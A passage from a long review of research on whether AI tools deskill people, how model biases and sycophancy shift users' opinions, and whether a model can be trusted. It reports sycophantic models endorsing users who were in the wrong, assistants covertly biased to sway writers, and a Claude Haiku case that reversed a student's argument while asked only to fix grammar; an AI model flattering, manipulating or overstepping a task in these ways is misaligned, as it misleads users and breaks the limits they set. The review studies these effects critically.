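In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate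 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

If the tool caused this, the skill loss is serious, because doctors would be missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. For example, the workload grew. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. However, they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients, or how long each doctor spent looking.

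The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. In the three months after the tool arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than they had done alone before, although pooled trials suggest that such tools raise the rate by about eight points. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become so much worse that they struggled even with help. If they had become worse only when working alone, the gap between days with and without AI should have been unusually large, but it was just 2.9 points. Although the samples are small, they suggest that a change in patients or workload explains at least part of the fall.

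Chance may also have contributed, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it had been highest, at 39.7 per cent. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker, because a doctor losing skill would probably miss small adenomas first.

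Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. If so, they were making less effort, like the adults who skipped fraction problems, and they might try harder again once they knew the tool was not coming back.

In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, to test what happens after the tool is removed. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

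| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but that effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

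This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The tool also didn't improve their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline was real but temporary, since the Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian study can't confirm this because it has no unaided examinations from the period when doctors had the tool. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

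### Programmers, accountants and Go players

The evidence on programmers is thinner. Shen and Tamkin's experiment showed that participants learned less with AI, but not that they lost skills they already had. No published study appears to have tested how well programmers code without AI before and after a long period of using it, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* described causal evidence as still "pending" in July 2026. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it examined how they experienced their work. Their attention shifted modestly towards checking code, which doesn't show whether they could still write it.

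*AIDA* (2026) looked at developers who write automated programs for trading on blockchains. When AI services failed, the developers stopped releasing new programs, while the ones already running kept trading. This shows that the developers relied on AI to write code, but not that they had forgotten how, because someone who could write a program by hand in a day might still prefer to wait an hour for the service to return.

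*Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian users who lost access to ChatGPT. Overall, the quantity and quality of their output did not change significantly, and less experienced users did better without it. The study covered only a short period, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

The clearest case of forgetting involves an older technology. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks that it had done entirely for them for years. Many people rely on language models less fully, drafting one email with help and the next without, which may give them enough practice to keep the skill.

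Experts can also get better. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes research on professional Go players after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a human champion. The players began to make better moves, including ones nobody had recorded before. But Go players compete without AI, so they had good reason to study its moves and keep practising their own. The finalists in programming contests, whose progress showed no significant link with AI-style practice, also competed without AI and had the same incentive.

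### What surveys can show

Surveys have reached many more people, and the press often cites them as evidence of mental decline. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers. Those who had more confidence in AI for a task reported less critical thinking, according to a summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that heavier AI users offloaded more of their thinking and did worse on measures of critical thinking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework.

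None of these studies can show skill loss, because they questioned people only once and so have no *K*₀ (in the notation of the first section). Someone who scores badly on critical thinking and uses ChatGPT every day may have scored just as badly before it existed. People who dislike hard thinking may also be more likely to use AI, in which case the weak thinking came first. Statistical models like the one Choudhuri and colleagues fitted can show whether the answers are consistent with a causal theory, but the same answers may be just as consistent with causation in the opposite direction.

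Lee and Choudhuri also asked mainly about what people did, and people can stop doing something without losing the ability to do it. A lawyer who lets a model check her spelling thinks less about spelling, but she could probably still find the mistakes herself. An essay in the newsletter Contraptions (2025), written largely by AI, made a similar point about Kosmyna's brain recordings. It argued that someone using a model works like a manager, delegating and checking, so lower brain activity does not necessarily mean declining ability. The comparison is reasonable but less reassuring than the essay suggests, because managers can also lose the skills they used before they were promoted.

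Surveys can also miss a real loss of skill. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how much their skills have decayed, and that they often play down the loss. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but those who worry most may be the ones who keep practising.

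### Mathematical models of decline

With so few long studies, some researchers have turned to mathematics. Jolakoski and colleagues built a model of how AI might change two broad abilities over decades. *X* is fluid intelligence, or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *Y* is crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. In the case they examine most closely, the two abilities change over time as follows (with rounded numbers):

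d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244(1 + *nH*)*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161(1 + *pH*)*X*

Each ability fades in proportion to its own level and gets support from the other. *H* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as machines become more capable relative to people. *n* sets how much AI speeds up the fading of reasoning, and *p* sets how much it helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. Without AI, *X* settles at about 88 and *Y* at about 105, on a scale like that of IQ tests.

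In one set of runs, Jolakoski and colleagues fixed *n* at 0.5 and varied *p*. With *p* at 0.25, reasoning settled 5.8 points below its level without AI, and knowledge settled 4.1 points below. With *p* at 0.70, reasoning was still 2.1 points down, but knowledge was 3.4 points up. With *p* at 1.20, reasoning was 2.3 points up and knowledge 12.2. Knowledge supports reasoning in this model, so a large enough gain in knowledge can offset the direct harm to reasoning.

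These runs show that harm to one ability need not lower both, but they do not predict what will happen to anyone. The researchers chose *n* and *p* by hand, and no data show the value of either parameter or even whether it is positive. In the model, *H* depends on what machines can do and not on how much people delegate to them, so someone who never uses a chatbot would decline or improve exactly as much as someone who uses one all day. *H* also represents general intelligence, whereas the accountants forgot how to do particular tasks.

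*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates a rate of forgetting from data, but some of the data are unsuitable. It uses the 17 per cent exam deficit of the Turkish pupils who used GPT Base, which arose because they learned less, not because they forgot. It also uses the 21 per cent relative fall among the Polish doctors, which may partly reflect a change in their patients.

### Why losing a skill might not matter

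Even if a skill does fade, some philosophers would say that its owner has lost less than she thinks. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

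In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but not every book on a shelf. Otto nearly always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily, accepts what it contains without checking, and wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. They were less sure that the last of these conditions was necessary.

Clark applied the idea to language models in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that humans naturally build thinking systems that include tools, and that recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. "The brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done," he wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes. On this view, when a skill moves from the brain to a reliable tool, the person with the tool can do as much as before.

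A language model meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions less well than a notebook does. It is usually at hand and easy to use, but a careful user should check its answers before accepting them, and nobody can have already accepted a paragraph the model has just written. It is more like a knowledgeable colleague than a memory. One of Transformer's readers made the simpler objection that the evidence is compatible with people losing expertise, which most people would call becoming more stupid. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about what counts as part of the mind, Otto still can't find the museum without his notebook.

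The blogger Andy Masley gives a different reason not to worry. He argues that the amount of thinking to do isn't fixed, so a chatbot can do some of it without leaving less for people. Thinking often creates more to think about, and people who hand over one task can turn to another. He thinks people should still do their own thinking when it builds tacit knowledge they will need, shows care for someone else, is valuable as an experience, would be deceptive to fake, or concerns an important problem on which they don't fully trust the chatbot.

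*Outsourcing thinking*, a reply from January 2026, agrees that thinking is not a fixed quantity and accepts nearly all of Masley's exceptions, but argues that they cover much more of life than Masley supposes. Its author, who once studied the piano, could not learn to improvise jazz by practising improvisation alone. He also had to learn many existing tunes by heart, and his new phrases came from those. Similarly, a researcher who gives all her project administration to a chatbot gains time for research but may lose the overview she needs to make good decisions.

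These examples come from personal experience, but they show a gap in Masley's argument. New thinking replaces the old only if it exercises the same ability. A doctor who no longer has to search so hard for adenomas might use the spare attention to talk to her patient, and become a better doctor overall while getting worse at finding adenomas.

Whether a faded skill is a problem depends on what the user needs to be able to do. Some users go further and say that reliance on a tool can be excessive only in relation to a particular goal. Someone who wants a party invitation and has no wish to learn design loses nothing that matters to him when a model makes it. If he would otherwise have made no invitation, he hasn't missed any practice either. And if the model disappears, he can go back to doing such things slowly by hand.

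This is a sensible way to think about single tasks, and it explains why the same loss can matter to one person and not to another. But it assumes that people know what they will need later, can recover a skill when they need it, and can tell in the meantime whether the tool is doing the job well.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

People who think these worries are exaggerated often mention calculators and satellite navigation. Most adults would be slower at long division than they were at school, and few mind. Scientific American quotes Rinta-Kahila as saying that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, yet most drivers still choose to use it. These examples do show that people can lose a skill and be right not to miss it.

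Calculators and satellite navigation are a poor guide to the effects of language models. A calculator does a narrow job and gives the same answer every time. Satellite navigation makes mistakes, but a driver who arrives at the wrong place knows that something has gone wrong. A language model can do a whole task and explain why the result is right, and a reader may never discover its mistakes. It can therefore replace practice in many skills at once, including judging answers. Rinta-Kahila makes a similar distinction, calling generative AI the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation.

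### When the tool is missing or different

Otto owns his notebook, whereas a language model usually runs on the computers of a company that can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. The model can also stop working. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions that a failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, disrupted ChatGPT around the world.

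For most tasks, a few hours without a model are only a nuisance. Someone writing a report can wait or often switch to a competing model, but a surgeon can't stop halfway through an operation until a tool is working again. So the case for keeping an unaided skill depends more on how urgently someone might need it and whether there is a substitute than on how often the tool fails. A change in the model is harder to prepare for than an outage, because the user may not notice it. For example, a translator who relies on a model for legal terms needs to know those terms herself to spot that a new version handles them worse.

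Technology sometimes removes the need for the old skill. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

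The example shows that a reasonable fear can turn out to be mistaken. But Chehade learned this only afterwards, and surgeons still had to treat patients before the newer methods were good enough. He also says that people have to work towards such solutions. A hospital that lets a skill disappear because it expects better technology takes a risk with the patients who come in before it arrives.

### When checking needs the same skill

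In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch get little practice, and the more reliable the machine is, the less they get. Yet the machine is most likely to fail in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) makes much the same argument about AI. It also explains why an employer might let the problem grow. Keeping a worker involved in tasks that the AI does better reduces output now, while the benefit of her skill comes later, when the AI fails.

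Many jobs now depend on someone checking a model's work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, quotes a warning from Anthropic that junior engineers who rely on AI may never develop the skills to check the code it writes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* likewise warns that ultrasound trainees who measure organs only with AI may not recognise a wrong measurement, although it acknowledges that nobody has directly shown deskilling among ultrasound operators.

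Checking work sometimes takes less skill than doing it. A person who can't write a sorting program can still see whether its output is in order, and a programmer can run tests on code that she would have struggled to write. How much skill checking takes depends on the kind of error, and errors that appear in the output are often easier to catch than omissions. When a colonoscopy tool marks a harmless fold in the bowel, the doctor only has to look at that spot and dismiss it. But when the tool misses an adenoma, nothing on the screen marks it, and the doctor will find it only by searching as carefully as if she had no tool. The same is true when a model leaves an important clause out of a contract.

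Even trained people who have kept their skills may not get the full benefit of a model that is better at the task than they are. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where people can still catch the machine's errors. As models improve, people's corrections will make the result worse on more tasks, and for those tasks the ability to check is a weaker reason to keep practising.

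### Abilities people want for themselves

Even if a tool were perfect and permanent, some people would still keep a skill because they want to have it. *Outsourcing thinking* gives the example of remembering a friend's birthday. A chatbot could send the greeting every year, but someone who remembers the date herself also thinks about her friend, which is part of the friendship. Its author says this argument rests partly on his values and would hold whatever researchers found about cognitive decline.

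He doesn't apply the argument to what he calls functional text, such as recipes, documentation and computer code, and he accepts that a chatbot can help someone in a dispute with an insurance company. Others would make different exceptions. He finds it sad that people let a chatbot plan their holidays, but a parent with three children and one free evening may enjoy the holiday more without having to plan it.

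If over-reliance depends on a person's goals, losing a skill can still matter, because being able to do something can itself be a goal. Someone who plays the piano for pleasure gains nothing from a machine that plays better. Similarly, someone who wants to be able to put her own thoughts into words has a reason to write some things alone, even if a model would write them well. She may find that hard to remember when she is busy and just needs to finish a letter.

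## How the model's biases enter the user's thinking

Drafting with a model may change a person's opinions even if she keeps all her old skills. A model has biases, which are consistent leanings in its output. It may favour one side of a political question, for example, or agree with whoever is asking. Its suggestions can give her an idea before she has formed her own, its agreement can make her surer of what she already thought, and even a slight bias can influence her if she encounters it often enough.

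### Suggestions that arrive first

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

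People who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since they earned a fixed sum and could finish faster by accepting suggestions. But they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without using the assistant's suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task tended to favour its side.

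The participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction, and each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations.

Few people noticed the bias. Among those who shared the assistant's view, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not share it. People's memories of their own earlier opinions may also have shifted. When the researchers asked them at the end what they had thought before they started, their answers differed slightly depending on which assistant they had used.

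To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* (2026). Each had just written with a similar assistant, and watched a playback of their session as they talked. People often began with ideas of their own, but when they paused, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they stopped to read it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. They then only had to decide whether they agreed with the sentence, which was easier than working out what they thought about social media. Many accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict their views. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the point feel like theirs but usually didn't change it.

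Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for writing in response to an assistant's suggestions. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". A writer who accepts only true sentences can still produce a one-sided essay, because she never considers the points the assistant left out. Some participants who disliked the assistant's view argued against it, so the assistant still influenced which topics they wrote about. Yet most felt in control because they could edit or delete anything.

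Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that someone wrote about a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested text about it. This probably overstates the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already typed, so they had sometimes chosen the topic before it made a suggestion. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable one wrote more about friends, family and global connections.

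Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since tested more divisive questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the team ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people. On a five-point scale, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who did not. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help still called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

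Even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted toward the assistant's view. They probably didn't agree with it from the start, because in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the suggestions also had a stronger effect than the same arguments in a list. Seeing the arguments while writing therefore seems to add to their effect.

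The researchers deliberately made all these assistants biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported its side. Ordinary assistants usually have subtler leanings, so although the experiments show that a strongly biased assistant can influence people, they don't measure how much an ordinary one does.

Suggestions can also work against a bias the writer already has. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which 672 people evaluated job candidates with an AI writing assistant. When the assistant suggested stereotypically male traits for a female candidate, people rated her as more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

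### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can make the user's own opinion seem to have the support of an independent adviser, even without introducing a new one.

An adviser's support is weaker evidence that someone is right if the adviser also often supports people who are wrong. Suppose a man is right in half of his quarrels. A frank friend backs him 80 per cent of the time when he is right and 30 per cent when he is wrong. When she backs him, the chance that he is right is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. A sycophantic model backs him 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 85 per cent when he is wrong. Its support raises the chance only from 50 to 53 per cent, but he may find it just as reassuring as his friend's.

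*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. When people asked for general advice, the human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39 per cent of cases. The models did so in 77 to 94 per cent, according to The Decoder. The paper's headline figure is that models endorsed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, which appears to mean percentage points.

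The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but in 51 per cent of cases the models answered that the poster was not.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and the people users would otherwise ask. The human advice came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, who may be blunter with strangers than friends are with each other. The main rates also leave out answers that didn't clearly take a side. For general advice, the rate for a typical model therefore covers fewer than a third of the 3,027 questions, although the pattern was similar when the other answers were included. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

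Cheng and colleagues then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified for some participants and unjustified for others. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were than people who had talked to the disapproving version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

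Nobody in this experiment talked to a neutral model, so part of the gap may have come from the disapproving version making people blame themselves. The researchers also didn't know who had been at fault, so they can't say which group judged the quarrel better. A second experiment partly solves that problem by having 804 people imagine themselves in disputes from Reddit where the community had blamed the person they were playing. Those who read an approving answer rated themselves two points more in the right than those who read a disapproving one. The effect is large, but people may give up a view more easily when the quarrel isn't theirs.

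People preferred the approving model in both experiments. They rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their chance of using it again 13 per cent higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like approval because it lets them think well of themselves without changing anything. People also described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, perhaps partly because its answers included less about the other person's point of view.

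The experiments compared a flattering model with one that told people they had behaved badly, so the results don't show that anyone would choose flattery over tactful, balanced advice. If people do prefer flattery, developers who train models on users' ratings may make the next version more flattering.

The same thing could happen to someone who asks a model whether her essay's argument holds up. If the model praises a weak argument, she has a reason to stop revising it. These experiments, however, tested only personal disputes.

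### Small biases that grow with repetition

A bias too small to notice in one answer can matter over hundreds. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this with pictures of faces. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

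The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a program finds little pattern in its examples, it can still reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers gave it random answers of which 53 per cent were "more sad", and it learned to answer "more sad" every time.

A new group then judged 300 sets. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and decided whether to change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before they saw the program's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying it.

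This didn't happen when participants saw answers from other people instead. One reason is that their human partners were less biased, saying "more sad" 55 per cent of the time. Another is that participants paid less attention to human partners, changing their own answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with a person but 33 per cent of disagreements with the program.

Glickman and Sharot separated the effect of the program's stronger bias from the effect of people's respect for the program by misleading some people about their partner. People who thought the program was a person went from answering "more sad" 50.5 per cent of the time to 55.3 per cent. People who thought a person was a program went from 49.0 to 54.6 per cent. Both groups became more biased, but less so than people who knew they were working with a program, so both causes seem to have contributed.

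The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement if the program is accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. After they worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by about two points. Again, they gave their estimates before seeing the program's. By the researchers' measures, the two programs had equally large effects, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

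None of these programs was a language model. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, was the closest to everyday AI. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. People who had seen some of these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

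Opinions about the death penalty may be harder to shift than guesses about faces that people saw for half a second. Language models are more likely to shift quick judgements that people make repeatedly. For example, a teacher who marks 300 essays and compares each mark with a model's might start to favour long essays if the model does. If the model's marks are fairer than hers, she might become a better marker.

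### Conclusions without their reasons

All of these influences can leave someone with a view she can't support. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how people can hand over part of the work of forming and keeping beliefs to an AI system. The user then adopts a conclusion without the reasons for it.

Belief offloading has three conditions: the user comes to believe something partly because of what the model told her, she reasons from it or acts on it, and it continues to guide her later and in other situations. Asking a model to collect arguments for and against a policy counts as delegation, not belief offloading, if she then makes up her own mind.

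A single request can turn from cognitive offloading into belief offloading. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a model to help word a message to their partner about a problem. The model helps, but adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The help with wording is ordinary cognitive offloading. If the user starts an argument because of the remark and goes on thinking of the partner as disrespectful, they have also offloaded a belief.

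Someone who knows a conclusion but not the evidence for it will struggle to correct it. Suppose the councillor who wanted the town museum to be free learns from a model that free entry doubles the number of visitors. If she knows that the evidence comes from large cities, she can see that it may not apply to her town. If she doesn't know this, she can repeat the claim but can't tell which new facts should change her mind. One borrowed belief can also lead to many others. If she takes a model's word for which newspapers are reliable, its answer affects everything she later comes to believe from reading them.

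Guingrich and colleagues offer definitions and examples but no experiment, and they sometimes stretch the idea too far. Another of their examples sounds more like a habit than a belief. A newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries, follows its suggestion of an expensive shop and keeps going there.

Stack Overflow's *AI is becoming a second brain* describes research on real conversations with Claude that found severe "reality distortion", such as the model agreeing with a user's delusions, in about 0.076 per cent of them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The research also found that users tended to give above-average ratings to responses that undermined their own judgement.

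### How long the shifts last

These experiments provide very little evidence about whether the changes last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, which took about six minutes on average, and Cheng and colleagues questioned people immediately after their conversations. Glickman and Sharot saw bias grow from one block of trials to the next, but that isn't evidence that the bias would last a month.

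The shifts may well fade. Someone who rarely thinks about social media could go back to her old opinion as soon as she talks to her friends. But people in the writing experiments often supported the suggested points with their own words and experiences. Bhat and colleagues cite research showing that arguments people produce or develop themselves persuade them more than arguments from others, so these changes could last longer than the effect of reading an advertisement.

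Belief offloading requires a belief to persist, so the experiments have not yet fully shown it. To test for it, researchers could ask people for their opinions again after a month without the assistant and see whether they can give reasons for them. But even a short-lived effect may keep influencing someone who uses the same assistant every day, because each session can renew it.

### Editors, teachers and friends

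People also get many of their opinions from each other, often without the reasons. According to Stack Overflow, a patient given a diagnosis and a pill by a doctor will probably take the pill without checking the research. A history teacher who spends a month on the causes of a war and a day on its victims affects what her pupils think about, much as the biased assistants did. Friends often take each other's side in a quarrel.

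Most of the experiments don't show whether models have more influence than people do. The 2023 study had no human co-writers, and the two conversation experiments had no human confidants. An editor who kept proposing sentences against the death penalty might also move a writer by half a point. Guingrich and colleagues accept that other people may influence beliefs as much as models do, or more. Glickman and Sharot compared the two directly and found that people had less influence than the program. But those people were strangers who only answered "more sad" or "more happy", so the result is weak evidence of how much influence a trusted friend who can explain herself would have.

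Jakesch and colleagues mention one possible difference between human and model help. Earlier research found that human co-writers changed each other's opinions gradually, whereas participants in their own study leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. This may have more to do with timing than with whether the help is human. Editors usually comment on a draft, but autocomplete interrupts a sentence that the writer hasn't finished thinking through. A model that waited for a draft might therefore have less influence, though the persuasion experiment Fourie describes suggests the reduction might be small.

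Models differ most clearly from human editors and teachers in how many people a single bias can reach. A country's writers have thousands of editors and teachers, whose biases differ and partly cancel out, but millions of people use the same few models, so a small bias in one can push all its users in the same direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three autocomplete studies, told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". An accurate model could also correct a common mistake in millions of people. The company that runs a model can change what all its users see with a single update.

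## Whether a model can be trusted as a human interlocutor is

People accept influence from doctors, editors and friends partly because they trust them. Someone who talks through a decision with a language model may feel that she trusts it too. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust a model, because they disagree about what trust is.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, whatever his reasons for them. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, which leaves one open to harm that one doesn't expect them to do. Reliance and trust often go together. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper not to sell poisoned food because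 doing so would cut his profits, and also trust him not to want anyone hurt.

If Baier is right, a user can rely on a language model but can't trust it unless it has good will towards her, and nobody has shown that any model does. She may still have good reason to use it, just as Kant's neighbours had good reason to set their clocks by him. But a model often sounds kind, which may lead her to count on its good will when she should ask why it behaves as it does. It may be supportive more because it was trained on users' ratings, which tend to favour flattery, than because it cares about her.

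Baier also describes trusting as leaving something one values in another's care, with some freedom to decide how to look after it. The trusted person can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple oversteps the parents' trust, even if he means well. Claude Haiku made a similar mistake when it was supposed to fix a student's grammar and reversed her reason for doubting self-driving cars. Most people understand the limits of a task without being told, and users count on models to do the same.

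Later philosophers mostly dropped the requirement of good will, since a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. Some replaced it with commitment: to trust someone is to believe they have committed to doing something and to rely on them to do it. All these accounts limit trust to people, groups and perhaps some very complex machines. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that there is another kind of trust, which people can have in ropes, phones and the ground.

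Trusting something, in Nguyen's sense, means relying on it without asking whether it will work. A runner crossing a muddy field relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because she tests every step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and can think about something else. People have too little attention to question everything, so they let some things feed directly into what they think and do. Nguyen and his spouse share a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is shopping buys what is on it without wondering who added each item or why. Nguyen thinks that when something trusted in this way fails, people can feel betrayed by it, much as they feel betrayed by a failing memory.

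By this standard a user can trust a language model, and many people do. Whether she should depends on the task. If she lets it correct her spelling, the whole benefit is that she doesn't have to question each change. If she wants a partner to think with, trusting it defeats the purpose, because she is supposed to be examining the ideas. Nguyen writes that trust passes on a conclusion "shorn of its support", which is how belief offloading leaves people with views they can't defend.

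Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they build every new technology into their thinking too readily. He worries especially about complex tools that can change without their users noticing. If Google changes how its search engine ranks pages, it also changes what its users pay attention to, and they may never find out. The same is true when a company updates a language model.

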